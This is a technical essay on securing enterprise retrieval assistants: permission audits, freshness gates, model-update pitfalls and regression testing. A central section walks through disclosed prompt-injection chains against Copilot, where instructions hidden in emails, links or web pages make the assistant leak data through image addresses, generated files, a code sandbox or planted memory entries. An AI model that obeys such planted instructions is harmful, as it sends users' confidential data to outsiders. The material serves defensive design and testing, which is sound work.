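When a file is shared too widely in SharePoint, faster syncs don't help, and a live check would confirm that the employee may open it. Someone has to correct the sharing settings, preferably before the company connects an assistant to SharePoint.

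### Auditing for drift

An audit should compare the permissions in the index with those at the source. For each file, let S be the readers according to SharePoint and I the readers according to the index, after expanding all groups. Then

possible leaks = I \ S  
possible wrongful blocks = S \ I

1. Read both sets for every file. In Azure AI Search, an administrator can temporarily make the permission fields visible and run an elevated-read query, which ignores the usual user filter. The account that runs it can read the whole index, so very few people should have it.
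2. Check every chunk, not just one per file. Look for chunks with empty lists and chunks whose source file no longer exists.
3. Send an alert for any difference older than the sync interval, and immediately for an extra reader on a highly restricted file.
4. Remove a test user from a planted file, then from its folder, a group and a nested group, and time how long each change takes to reach the search.

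Just before a nightly sync, an audit program that compares the source permissions with the index's copy should find about 40 revocations that haven't yet reached the index. If it finds none for a week, it is probably reading the same copy twice.

The gate should also refuse to use permissions beyond a maximum age A. If s is the time of the last successful check against the source, the rule for user u, chunk c and time t is

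allow(u, c, t) = (u is on c's list) and (t − s ≤ A)

If permissions sync every midnight, a 36-hour limit on their age leaves time for a late run. If a run fails completely, restricted files become unavailable at noon and somebody will notice. A company could set a longer limit for public material so that one failed sync doesn't shut down the whole assistant.

The rule that hides expired items should calculate their age during each search, so that it doesn't depend on a background task. Xu and colleagues found that when the task that hid expired items shared a queue with slow verification work, the items stayed visible for up to 50 times the time limit. With a separate scheduler, they stayed visible for about the time limit.

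The time s must be when the file's effective permissions, including inherited ones, were last checked. Azure's indexer can finish successfully without detecting that a folder has changed, so using the time of its last run would make an old permission list appear current. With correct times, the limit also protects against old backups. Monday night's copy, restored on Thursday night, would already be past the 36-hour limit, so the gate would withhold its restricted files until their permissions were checked again.

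The comparison can't find a file that is shared too widely, because S and I are the same for that file. To find these files, the company can list its most sensitive files by number of readers and ask each owner who needs access. An owner who is instead shown a list of 2,000 names and asked whether it looks right is likely to say yes quickly.

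## Attacks that link several weaknesses

An outsider can get data out of a company even if the gate's code is correct and its permissions are current. Suppose a lawyer on the deal team asks the assistant to summarise this week's news about the acquisition. The search runs with her permissions, so the gate lets through both the acquisition file and an unread email in her mailbox from a stranger. The email contains instructions written for the assistant. If the model follows them, it can send the purchase price out of the company, for example by putting it in the web address of an image that her browser loads automatically.

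This attack is indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in what it reads as if its user had given them. The attacker never signs in or searches the index. Searching with the user's rights keeps the acquisition file from the sales employee, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the lawyer has the rights the attacker needs.

The subset property holds throughout, since the lawyer may read every chunk in the model's input. But that property covers only the person asking. If some of the output also reaches another person r, the input is certain to be safe only if

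C(u, q, t) ⊆ P(u, t) ∩ P(r, t)

For a stranger, P(r, t) contains little more than the company's public material and the stranger's own emails. The gate can't apply this rule during the search because the output's destination is still unknown. The rule would also be too strict for everyday use, since the lawyer couldn't send the seller a letter the assistant drafted with an internal memo in its input. The system therefore needs a separate check at each point where output leaves it.

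Tight permissions still limit the damage. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft Through Emails*, Tamilselvan (2026) points out that they narrow what Copilot can retrieve, although permission to retrieve a file doesn't include permission to send it outside the organization. If only six people may read the acquisition file, the attacker has to reach one of them. Excluding the file from processing would protect it even if the attacker reached all six.

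### The boundaries a chain crosses

An exploit chain against a retrieval system has four steps. Untrusted content enters the model's input, the model treats it as an instruction, the system retrieves private data, and an output channel carries the data out. The retrieval step needs no fault, because the user has permission to read the data. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

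The private data doesn't have to come from the same search as the attacker's text. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, notes that an attack could expose anything in Copilot's input, including the earlier conversation. If the lawyer discussed the price and later asked about office parking in the same conversation, a malicious email retrieved for the parking question could still expose the price.

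Each weakness can look minor to the team responsible for it. A model that follows instructions in a stranger's email is only a nuisance if it can't send anything, and a service that fetches outside web addresses is harmless if nobody can put secret data in those addresses. Blocking any step the attack needs will stop it, so a defender can choose the step that is easiest or most reliable to block.

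### Four disclosed cases

Researchers disclosed four such attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants between June 2025 and December 2026. Microsoft has fixed all of them.

| Case | Boundaries that failed | What the user had to do | Fix | Known harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Copilot treated an email as an instruction; a link filter and a browser policy let data out | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Completed in May 2025 | None, by Microsoft's account |
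| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Copilot ran text from a link as a prompt; the browser loaded an unsafe image, and Bing forwarded the data | Click one link | In place by the disclosure on 15 June | None mentioned in the disclosure |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Copilot treated text from links and web pages as instructions, and stored some of them in its memory | Interact in some way, such as asking for a summary of a page | 18 August 2026 | None, by Microsoft's account |
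| ReLeak, December 2026 | Copilot treated an email as an instruction; data left through images, generated files or a code sandbox | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | None known to the discoverers |

Security researchers call EchoLeak and ReLeak "zero-click" attacks because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything. The victim does have to ask Copilot something that retrieves the email. This requirement does little to prevent the attack, because a long email becomes several chunks, and each can match questions on a different topic.

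Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes the 2025 attack as a series of bypassed safeguards. A classifier failed to recognise the email as an attack, and a filter for outside links missed some ways of writing them. The browser allowed Copilot's page to load images only from sites that Microsoft trusted, but a service on one of those sites would fetch an outside address on request. The data could therefore pass through Microsoft's own servers without violating the browser's policy. Ravia could also make Copilot omit the malicious email from its cited sources.

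Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that sent data out in a similar way but started differently, with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained text for Copilot's search box. Copilot ran the text as a prompt when the victim clicked, so the index didn't need to contain anything malicious. Microsoft's safeguard for making images in an answer harmless acted only when the answer was complete, and by then the browser had loaded the image. Bing, which was on the list of permitted image sites, fetched the attacker's address.

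CoSnitch is less relevant to company indexes, because Microsoft lists the affected product as Copilot Web, but its use of Copilot's memory still matters here. United Nations University explains that a web page could contain hidden instructions, which Copilot saved to the user's memory profile when asked to summarise the page. The instructions remained through password changes and new devices until the user reset the memory. A company that keeps assistant memories should therefore record where each entry came from, or it won't be able to find the planted ones after it fixes the flaw.

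*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), from Cato AI Labs, the renamed team behind EchoLeak, disclosed three chains that all begin with an email. In the first, a trusted Microsoft service again forwarded data from an image address. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) identifies the service as Bing and notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed a click.

The second chain used documents that Copilot created and saved to OneDrive or SharePoint. Between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, Microsoft's servers requested a link inside the document, even if nobody had opened it, and the request carried the data out. Cato thought the requests looked like automated link inspection, which is presumably meant to protect users.

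The third chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in a sandbox (an isolated environment). Microsoft had promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave, but Cato's code sent confidential data directly to an outside server. As Tamilselvan explains, settings that tell a program how to connect can't replace a block in the network itself.

No victims are known, but customers would have had trouble spotting these attacks. The gate's log would show a user reading permitted files, and in most of the chains the outgoing request came from Microsoft's servers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers didn't reach customers' data through EchoLeak. Microsoft can examine its servers' records, so this is stronger evidence than a researcher being unaware of any victims,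 though Microsoft is speaking about its own product.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which attack chains to prioritize. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). A security team that handles only flaws scored 7 or above would have acted on SearchLeak only if it used the database's score.

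### Has progress been too slow?

Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Cato thinks "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The evidence is fairly strong. An outside email could still give Copilot instructions a year later, and Microsoft's defences against injected instructions failed in all three new attack chains. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* claims that researchers had disclosed the same attack path almost a year before EchoLeak itself.

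The image channel is harder to excuse. Ravia's 2025 disclosure listed every site from which Copilot could load images, including Bing. Anyone could have asked then which of those sites would fetch an outside address. Varonis used Bing to do this in 2026, and Cato still found a working Bing route after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. Microsoft seems to have fixed individual routes without removing the general problem.

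Microsoft fixed every reported chain on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Some repairs were slow, but the repair times don't show that Microsoft ignored reports. Fixing EchoLeak took about four months, from January to May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Fixing CoSnitch took about eight. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw in four to seven weeks and the other two in roughly 12 to 16. Fixing Reprompt, an earlier attack that Varonis found in the consumer version of Copilot, took from August 2025 to January 2026, according to The Next Web.

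The number of disclosures can rise without security getting worse. Copilot can now create files and run code, so researchers have more to attack. Cato also used AI agents to generate tests and learn from Copilot's refusals, which makes flaws easier to find. Cato, Varonis and Zenity all sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in reporting that security is poor.

Cato's criticism is fair about the shared cause, which is that Copilot can't reliably distinguish content from instructions, but less fair about Microsoft's response to individual reports. Customers should expect more chains of this kind, even after the latest patch.

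### Choosing which link to break

The most direct measure is to keep untrusted content out of retrieval. In 2026 Microsoft introduced an option, off by default, to exclude external email from Copilot. EchoLeak and all three ReLeak chains began with an external email, so the option should block attacks that start this way if it keeps every such email out of the model's input. This is an improvement on 2025, when Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. The option wouldn't have stopped SearchLeak, which began with a link.

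External email is included by default because the assistant is much less useful without it. A sales employee who asks what a customer wanted last week needs the customer's emails, and the deal team needs emails from its outside advisers. A company that builds its own gate can exclude external email for selected users only, or admit messages from named senders, but an attacker who takes over an adviser's account can still get text through the second kind of gate. Outside text also arrives in shared documents and in messages forwarded by colleagues.

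A less drastic measure lets the assistant use both external and restricted material, but never together. Let E be the chunks that outsiders wrote and R the restricted ones. The gate then requires

C ∩ E = ∅ or C ∩ R = ∅

The gate blocks the acquisition file once a stranger's email is in the conversation, and blocks strangers' emails once the file is in it. Ordinary code can enforce this rule if ingestion labels each chunk with its origin. The rule has to cover the whole conversation and any stored memories, because otherwise an instruction that arrived in the morning could affect how the model uses a file retrieved in the afternoon. Users can no longer ask questions that need both sources, such as whether the seller's latest offer is within the board's limits. The lawyer would have to ask about each document in a separate conversation and compare the answers herself, which seems reasonable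 for the acquisition file.

Restricting output channels inconveniences users less. The assistant can show plain text without loading outside images, and the network can block all traffic from the code sandbox. Users lose some pictures and clickable sources, and their programs can't download data. Varonis recommends reviewing every permitted site, because any site that fetches an address on request could be used to send data out. The safeguard also has to clean each part of an answer before the browser displays it, because SearchLeak succeeded after the browser had displayed content but before that content was cleaned.

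Finding every route by which data can leave is difficult. Tamilselvan notes that a browser rule can't control what a document scanner does, and Microsoft missed three such routes in a product it knows well. A small assistant that only displays text has far fewer. Its builder can block outgoing connections by default for every component, including the services that process its files, and allow specific destinations as needed. A customer of a hosted assistant usually can't do this and has to rely more on permissions, exclusions and control over what content enters the system.

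Asking the user to confirm works for deliberate actions, such as sending an email or sharing a file. The request should show the recipient and the exact content, because "Allow the assistant to continue?" gives the user nothing to judge. Each request is an interruption, and people who approve dozens a day will stop reading them. Confirmation also doesn't stop data from leaving through a step that the system doesn't recognise as an action, as in the first two ReLeak chains, where no step looked like sending anything.

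Classifiers that look for malicious instructions are useful only in addition to other controls. Ravia considers detection inherently difficult, though not impossible, because ordinary emails are full of instructions to their human readers. If the invented company receives 40,000 legitimate external emails a day, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of them would hide 400. An attacker whose first attempt fails can also try again. Relying on the answering model to refuse has the same weaknesses as leaving any other access decision to a model.

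Restricting the output channels is the best first step for most companies, because code can enforce the limits and users lose little. The separation rule should also apply to the few people who can read the most damaging files. If they can manage without the assistant on those files, the company can exclude the files from processing instead.

### Testing the links separately

A tester can check most of these measures without a working attack. To test the exits, the tester places an address directly in the output of a test system. The address points to a server that the company controls and contains a harmless invented secret. If the server receives a request, that exit is open. The test should cover displayed answers, generated files and code in the sandbox, and the tester should watch the server for well over eight minutes to catch delayed requests like those in ReLeak's second chain.

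The separation rule is just as easy to test. The tester puts a harmless message labelled as external in a conversation, asks for a restricted document planted for the test, and checks in the prompt that the gate kept the two apart. These results remain valid until someone changes the code, the settings or a connected service. Tests of whether the model obeys hidden instructions go out of date sooner, because a new model that follows its users' instructions more closely may also follow an attacker's.

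## How a model update changes the meaning of retrieval instructions

The model often decides whether to search, which source to use and what words to search for. A model update can change all of these decisions, because they depend on how the model reads text. It can't change a permission check that runs in code outside the model, so the same search by the same user returns the same permitted chunks as before.

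A developer can find the affected steps by imagining the model replaced with a program that produces random text. If a forbidden chunk could then get through, the system relies on the model for access control, and an update may change who can see what.

### One instruction, two readings

A retrieval instruction tells the model when to search, which source to use and how to treat the results. Suppose the invented company's assistant has this one:

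> Answer questions about company plans from published announcements. If they don't settle the question, search the project files.

The tool that searches the project files runs under the assistant's service account because its developer assumed that only project teams' questions would reach it. The retrieval instruction therefore works as an access rule, although nobody wrote it as one.

The sales employee asks, "Are we buying another company this year?" The only relevant announcement says the company doesn't comment on acquisitions. A model that reads the instruction literally treats the question as unanswered, searches the project files and retrieves the acquisition file. A model that tries to infer what the developer wanted may take "no comment" as the company's answer and not search the project files.

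The literal reading can also be the safer one. Suppose the employee asks what the company has published about acquisitions, and mentions wanting the full picture before a client meeting. The literal model stops at the announcements because they answer the question. The other model may interpret "the full picture" as including the project files. Replacing either model with the other fixes one leak but introduces another, even though the instruction is the same.

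If the project search used the employee's own token, neither model could retrieve the acquisition file. An update might still make answers slower or less complete, but it couldn't cause this leak.

### How providers describe their models

Several migration guides from model providers describe this kind of shift. According to Microsoft's *Understand model changes in GPT 5.1+*, GPT-5.0 was "literal-first", meaning it followed numbered steps exactly and avoided filling in missing information. GPT-5.1 is "intent-first", so it fills gaps, infers missing steps and replans when instructions are incomplete. Microsoft lists retrieval steps and formatting among the "control signals" that influence how strictly the model follows a procedure. A numbered list can therefore make the model follow an order that the prompt's author didn't intend.

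OpenAI's *Model guidance*, by contrast, describes the later GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts "in a literal and thorough manner" and advises developers not to treat it as a drop-in replacement for earlier models. OpenAI's newest guide, *Using GPT-6*, covers two more changes. The table also includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | How the provider describes its reading of instructions |
|---|---|
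| GPT-5.0 | Literal, step by step |
| GPT-5.1 | Looks for intent, fills gaps and replans |
| GPT-5.5 | Literal and thorough |
| GPT-5.6 | Better at inferring the user's underlying goal |
| GPT-6 Astra | Follows instructions better, is more sensitive to those in files, and asks more questions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Literal where earlier Claude models read loosely or skipped parts |

The guides describe the models' behaviour without measuring it, and the companies may not mean the same thing by "literal". Microsoft also describes GPT-5.1 as following precise and complete instructions more closely than GPT-5.0, so the shift towards inferring intent matters most where an instruction leaves something unspecified. Even so, the guides are good evidence that updates don't consistently make models more literal or less literal. A team that used each GPT model in turn would have had to adjust its prompts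 for literal reading, then for inferred intent, then for literal reading again.

A fix for one model can therefore cause problems with the next. Microsoft suggests a temporary header that makes GPT-5.1 behave more like GPT-5.0. If a team forgets to remove the header before moving to GPT-5.5, it may make an already literal model interpret instructions too literally.

Shortening an old prompt can also remove an access rule by mistake. OpenAI advises developers to remove detailed step-by-step guidance for GPT-5.5 and to reserve words like "never" and "only" for true invariants. This is sensible for most prompts, but an access rule can look like an ordinary procedural step. A developer who deletes "First check which team the user is on" as unnecessary may remove the only instruction that keeps the sales employee out of the project files. The team should move such rules into code before it trims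 the prompt.

### Steps, sources and search arguments

Microsoft warns that GPT-5.1 may reorder, blend, add or remove steps. This does little harm when the steps are "extract the figures" and "summarise them". It matters much more for "look up the user's team, then search that team's files", because the access control depends on the order. If the model calls both steps at once, forbidden text may enter its input before the lookup finishes, as in the premature reads that Zhao and Lin counted.

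New features can separate the team lookup from the search that depends on it, even if the model understands the instruction. GPT-6 supports asynchronous tools, which let the model call other tools while the application is still running one. If a developer marks the team lookup as asynchronous, the model could start the search before it knows the result. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* suggests a sentence that has the model request together all items that don't depend on one another's results. This saves time, but the search tool will run without the lookup, so the model has to recognise that the search depends on it. Putting the lookup inside the search tool prevents any model from searching without it.

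A new model may also search less. Anthropic reports that at low effort, a setting that reduces how much the model thinks, Fable 5.1 is less likely than Fable 5 to call a search tool and more likely to answer from memory. Skipping a search avoids retrieving forbidden text, but it also skips the search's permission check, so the model may answer from chunks that remain in the conversation after the user has lost access to them. The gate should therefore check the whole prompt before each call to the model, even when there was no new search.

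Other updates lead to more searching. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the default effort as medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2, so a request that omits the setting runs one level higher after the switch. OpenAI warns that higher effort can cause unnecessary searching when a model has open-ended access to tools. If the invented company's assistant went from one search per question to three, it would put 240,000 chunks a day into prompts instead of 80,000, and a bug that leaked a fixed share of chunks would leak three times as many.

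The model may also write part of the search filter. Suppose the search tool accepts these arguments:

```
search_files(query, department)        # the model fills in both
```

The old model always put "sales" in the department field for a sales employee. The new one decides that a question about acquisitions concerns the whole company and enters "all". Anthropic offers a strict mode that makes a tool call match its declared format, but "all" may be a perfectly valid value. The server should fill in any field that grants access:

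```
search_files(query)                    # the model fills in the query
    filter = readers_filter(user.token)    # the server adds this
```

The model can still have an optional department field, as long as the server applies it on top of the permission filter, so that it can only narrow the results.

### Refusals and rejected settings

Some systems use a filter model to approve each passage, and ordinary code to interpret its reply:

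```
reply = filter_model("May this user see this passage?")
if "cannot" in reply:
    withhold(passage)
else:
    release(passage)                   # unfamiliar wording ends up here
```

Code that withholds a passage only when it finds certain wording in the filter model's reply can fail after a model update. It may work while the model writes "The user cannot see this," but if a new model writes "Only the deal team has access," the code releases the passage even though the model correctly judged that the user should not see it. The code should instead release a passage only when the reply is exactly an agreed word, such as ALLOW.

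An update can also change where the answer appears in the response. Fable 5.2 puts thinking blocks (records of its reasoning) first, so Anthropic tells developers moving from Claude Opus 5 with thinking switched off to stop treating the first block as the answer. Code that reads the first block and treats missing text as an empty string would not find the word "cannot" and would release the passage.

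A separate safety system may decline the request before the filter model can judge it. Anthropic marks such responses with the stop reason "refusal", and its classifiers for Fable 5.2 cover more categories than those for Opus 5. Developers can have the service rerun a declined request on another model, currently Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. That reduces failed requests, but a filter could then have two models making access decisions and interpreting the instructions differently. An access filter should treat a declined request as a refusal to release the passage.

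An update can also remove a setting that the access design relied on. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 let a developer force the model to call a named tool, such as one that checks access. Fable 5.2 rejects such a request with an error, as Fable 5.1 already did. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the same restriction for that model. A developer who wants to keep the assistant running might write:

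```
try:
    reply = ask(question, must_call = "check_access")
except BadRequest:
    reply = ask(question)              # works again, but with no forced check
```

The second request succeeds, so the assistant seems to have recovered, but it now fails open. Anthropic recommends naming the required tool in the instructions instead. That is reasonable when the tool only formats the answer, but for an access check it replaces an enforced setting with a rule in the prompt. The application should call `check_access` itself before it sends anything to the model.

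GPT-6 Astra no longer supports log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the options that return them. A filter that releases a passage when the probability of "no" is below 5% will release every passage if its code treats a missing probability as zero. Astra also supports tool calls only through OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, so switching to Astra may mean rewriting the code around the filter as well as changing the model's name.

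Fable 5.2 introduces an error that affects revocation. The service rejects a request if the application has edited earlier messages and then sends back thinking blocks that followed them. A gate may need to make this kind of edit, for example to delete acquisition chunks from the lawyer's conversation after she leaves the deal team. If an error handler restored the original conversation, the request would succeed, but the model would receive the revoked text again.

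Anthropic offers a setting that drops the affected thinking blocks, but recommends it only as a stopgap because it can increase token use. After a revocation, dropping the blocks is right anyway because they may repeat the deleted text. The model's earlier answers may repeat it too, so the simplest safe response is to start a new conversation.

### Replacing the embedding model

The embedding model is separate from the model that writes the answers and is updated separately. A vector from one embedding model generally can't be compared with a vector from another. The search engine will usually return an error if the vectors have different lengths, but if the lengths match, the search runs and produces a ranking that means very little. To change embedding models, the company therefore has to convert all 500,000 chunks again, then switch the search to the new vectors and the questions to the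 new model at the same moment.

An access list in the metadata works as before, because it doesn't depend on the vectors. But the rebuild has to copy every list correctly and apply any revocations made while it was running. The rebuild program is a likely place for a bug because a company uses it only once every year or two.

Similarity thresholds need new values even if the rebuild goes perfectly. Suppose a cache reuses an answer when two questions have a similarity of at least 0.94. With the old embedding model, "Are we buying another company?" and "Is another company buying us?" score 0.85, so the assistant answers them separately. With the new model they score 0.95, so someone who asks the second question gets the cached answer to the first. If the cache also ignores permissions, that answer may contain confidential information the person isn't allowed to see.

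A model update can also make a filter withhold too little. Suppose a filter withholds any chunk that scores above 0.80 against a sample of acquisition documents. If the new model scores closely related documents at around 0.65, the filter stops withholding them. The same cosine score can indicate different degrees of similarity in different models, so the company should score known examples with the new model and choose a new threshold.

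Designs that separate policies by adding a block of length M to each vector have another value to check. The condition M² > 2 assumes that the original vectors have length 1. If the new model produces vectors of up to length L, a question and a chunk under the same policy score at least M² − L², while those under different policies score at most L². The condition becomes

M² > 2L²

With M = 1.5, the guarantee holds for vectors of length 1 but fails for vectors of length 2, which need M to exceed about 2.83. Rescaling the new vectors to length 1 before adding the block avoids this.

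### Do better instruction-followers leak more?

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) tested fourteen models with six published attacks on retrieval systems. In each attack, a user sends 200 questions, each combining a search topic with an instruction to repeat the retrieved text. The tests had no access lists, so they measure how readily a model repeats its input but can't show whether an access check would have kept a forbidden chunk out.

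Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as a leak if it reproduced more than about half of a retrieved chunk. Models that scored higher on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, tended to have higher leak rates (r = 0.578, p = 0.039).

The correlation is moderate and uncertain. Squaring it gives 0.33, so differences in IFEval scores account for about a third of the variation in leak rates. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.85. (The published p-value fits thirteen models better than fourteen, so one may have lacked a score.)

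It also says little about any single upgrade. If both measures followed a bell curve, the chance that the better instruction-follower in a random pair also leaks more would be

1/2 + arcsin(0.578)/π ≈ 0.70

The model that follows instructions better would leak less in about 30% of pairs and more in the other 70%. These figures apply to two models picked at random, often from different companies, but an upgrade usually replaces a model with its successor from the same company. That company may have trained the new model specifically to resist attacks.

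Individual results vary more than the correlation suggests. This table shows the percentage of questions that triggered a leak in four of the models when tested on a collection of Enron emails.

| Attack | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen-3-8B | Qwen-3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 0.2 | 84.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| GEN-PIDE | 49.5 | 77.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| DGEA | 54.8 | 93.0 | 83.5 | 98.0 |
| RAG-Thief | 97.3 | 4.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
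| PoR | 12.0 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 58.5 |
| IKEA | 3.8 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 5.0 |

A company that replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-5.1 would become much more vulnerable to the PoR attack and almost immune to the RAG-Thief attack. Moving from the small Qwen model to the large one reduces leaks under four attacks and increases them under two. A company that tested only one attack could easily draw the wrong conclusion about either upgrade.

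Zhang and colleagues also found that they could estimate total leakage by multiplying two numbers: how much of the collection the questions retrieve, and how often the model obeys the order to repeat it. For PoR against GPT-5.1 on the emails, retrieval reached 85.7% of the possible maximum and the model obeyed 99.0% of the time:

0.857 × 0.990 ≈ 84.8%

A new answering model mainly changes how often the system obeys instructions. A new query rewriter, a helper model that turns one question into several searches, changes how much the system retrieves. Adding a rewriter made even poorly designed attacks retrieve more, so replacing a helper model can increase the risk even if the answering model stays the same.

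An update can also make a model better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 resists it better than Opus 4.6 and also follows instructions substantially better. Both can improve together because a company can train a model to follow its developer's instructions and ignore a stranger's. OpenAI, however, warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in files and recommends auditing the files it can read. The warning concerns instruction files that developers write for agents, but a malicious document in an index also reaches the model as text, so the same sensitivity might help an attacker.

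More resistance isn't always an improvement for users, since it can come with more refusals of authorised requests, as in SudoBench.

### Changes under the same model name

An operator needs to know that the model has changed before it can act on a migration guide. Some model names are aliases, which a provider can redirect to a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine providers they examined published a central list of the version each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety report.

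The provider can also change the system's behaviour without replacing the model, for example by editing a hidden system prompt, a safety classifier or the rules that choose between models. In three incidents in 2025, Grok, the assistant on the social network X, answered users under a modified system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In its automatic mode, Microsoft's GPT-5.1 system can use different models for different parts of one request, so two models may interpret the same retrieval instruction on the same day.

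*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an early study of changing behaviour, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study found large changes on several tasks, but it isn't evidence of a secret update because the researchers deliberately compared versions with different labels. Even the same version gave different answers when they repeated a question, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, so some difference between two tests is normal.

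*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) comes closer to showing an unannounced change. In its tests, ChatGPT-5 behaved very differently in early October than it had in mid-August through the same interface. Kaplan, describing what appears to be the same experiment, notes that the provider could redirect the model name used in the tests to an updated version. The provider's naming system therefore allowed the change, but someone who relied on the name would have missed it.

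*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for changes. Every hour for over four months, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the first token in the reply. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers flagged only large, unusual shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

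The test can't show what changed. A shift could come from a new version of the model, or from different hardware or software with little effect on retrieval instructions. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the providers, and none confirmed the details, though one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they observed for a combined 6.9 years. That is encouraging but not proof of stability. If changes occur independently and the test catches them all, the 95% upper limit is

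−ln(0.05) / 6.9 ≈ 0.43 changes per endpoint per year

or about one every two years and four months. The method also needs log probabilities, so it won't work on GPT-6 Astra. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers, and reports using it on 131 endpoints.

Where possible, an operator should choose a fixed version instead of an alias. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic has used fixed identifiers since its Claude 4.6 models, and that the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents. With most other services, the operator must trust the provider's label. The same model can behave differently on different services, since Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't.

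Choosing a fixed version only postpones the update. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September, 143 days later. Customers of each service needed a tested replacement by that service's date.

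## Testing a model update before release

Before switching to a new model, an operator can run the old and new versions on the same requests and inspect every request whose outcome changes. This is much more informative than comparing average scores, which can be identical even when the two versions fail on different requests. However, it can't prove that the new version is safe.

### Listing and pinning every model

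The operator first lists every step that depends on a model. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a single question passing through a safety check, an intent classifier, a query rewriter, an answer generator and a formatter, each with its own prompt. Tursio, an enterprise search product, makes an average of 33 model calls per question, according to its developers in *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025). The list should also include the embedding model, any filter model, every similarity threshold and any code that interprets a model's reply.

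For each step, the operator records the exact model version, settings and prompt, and pins the version (fixes it so that it can't change) if the provider allows this. The system should also log any version identifier the provider returns with each response, because the name in the request may be an alias.

A team that changes the model and the prompts together can't tell which change caused a new failure. Badagi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the new model with the old prompts first, then testing any new prompts separately. Tursio's old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The comparison favours the old model, because the developers had adjusted the prompts until that model passed every test. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 also passed every test.

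Rewriting a prompt can also make answers worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to a prompt for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The number of retrieval answers that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 out of 30 to 9.

### A fixed set of requests

Commey suggests a test set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. An access test can reuse the planted documents, with each question asked by both a permitted and a forbidden user. The set should also include ambiguous requests, such as the sales employee's request for "the full picture", and conversations in which a user loses access halfway through.

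*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including past failures in the test set and rerunning it after any change to the model, the prompts or the search ranking, and after major changes to the documents.

The test requests must stay the same between model versions. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash so that any edit to a case can be detected. In a trial, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. The operator should also freeze the test index and its permissions. Otherwise, a permission sync between the two runs could cause a difference that appears to come from the model update.

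### The same chunks, then the whole pipeline

In the first run, the operator gives both versions of the model identical prompts, including the retrieved chunks. Any difference in output then comes from how the model handles the text, or from chance. If the system has a filter model, both versions of it should judge the same users and passages.

In the second run, each version goes through the whole pipeline and chooses its own searches. Differences that appear only in this run probably come from search decisions, tool calls or the code around the model.

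Separating the two runs helps the operator avoid blaming the new model for an old search problem. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), the search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time, regardless of which model read the results. These misses accounted for 81% of the system's lost accuracy. Even with a better search, a tester who looked only at answers couldn't tell a search failure from a reading failure.

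The tester should check both the prompts and the answers in the second run. If a forbidden chunk enters the prompt only with the new model, the fault is still in the permission check. The old model had never made the search that exposed it. Keeping the old model would leave the fault in place, and another question could expose it.

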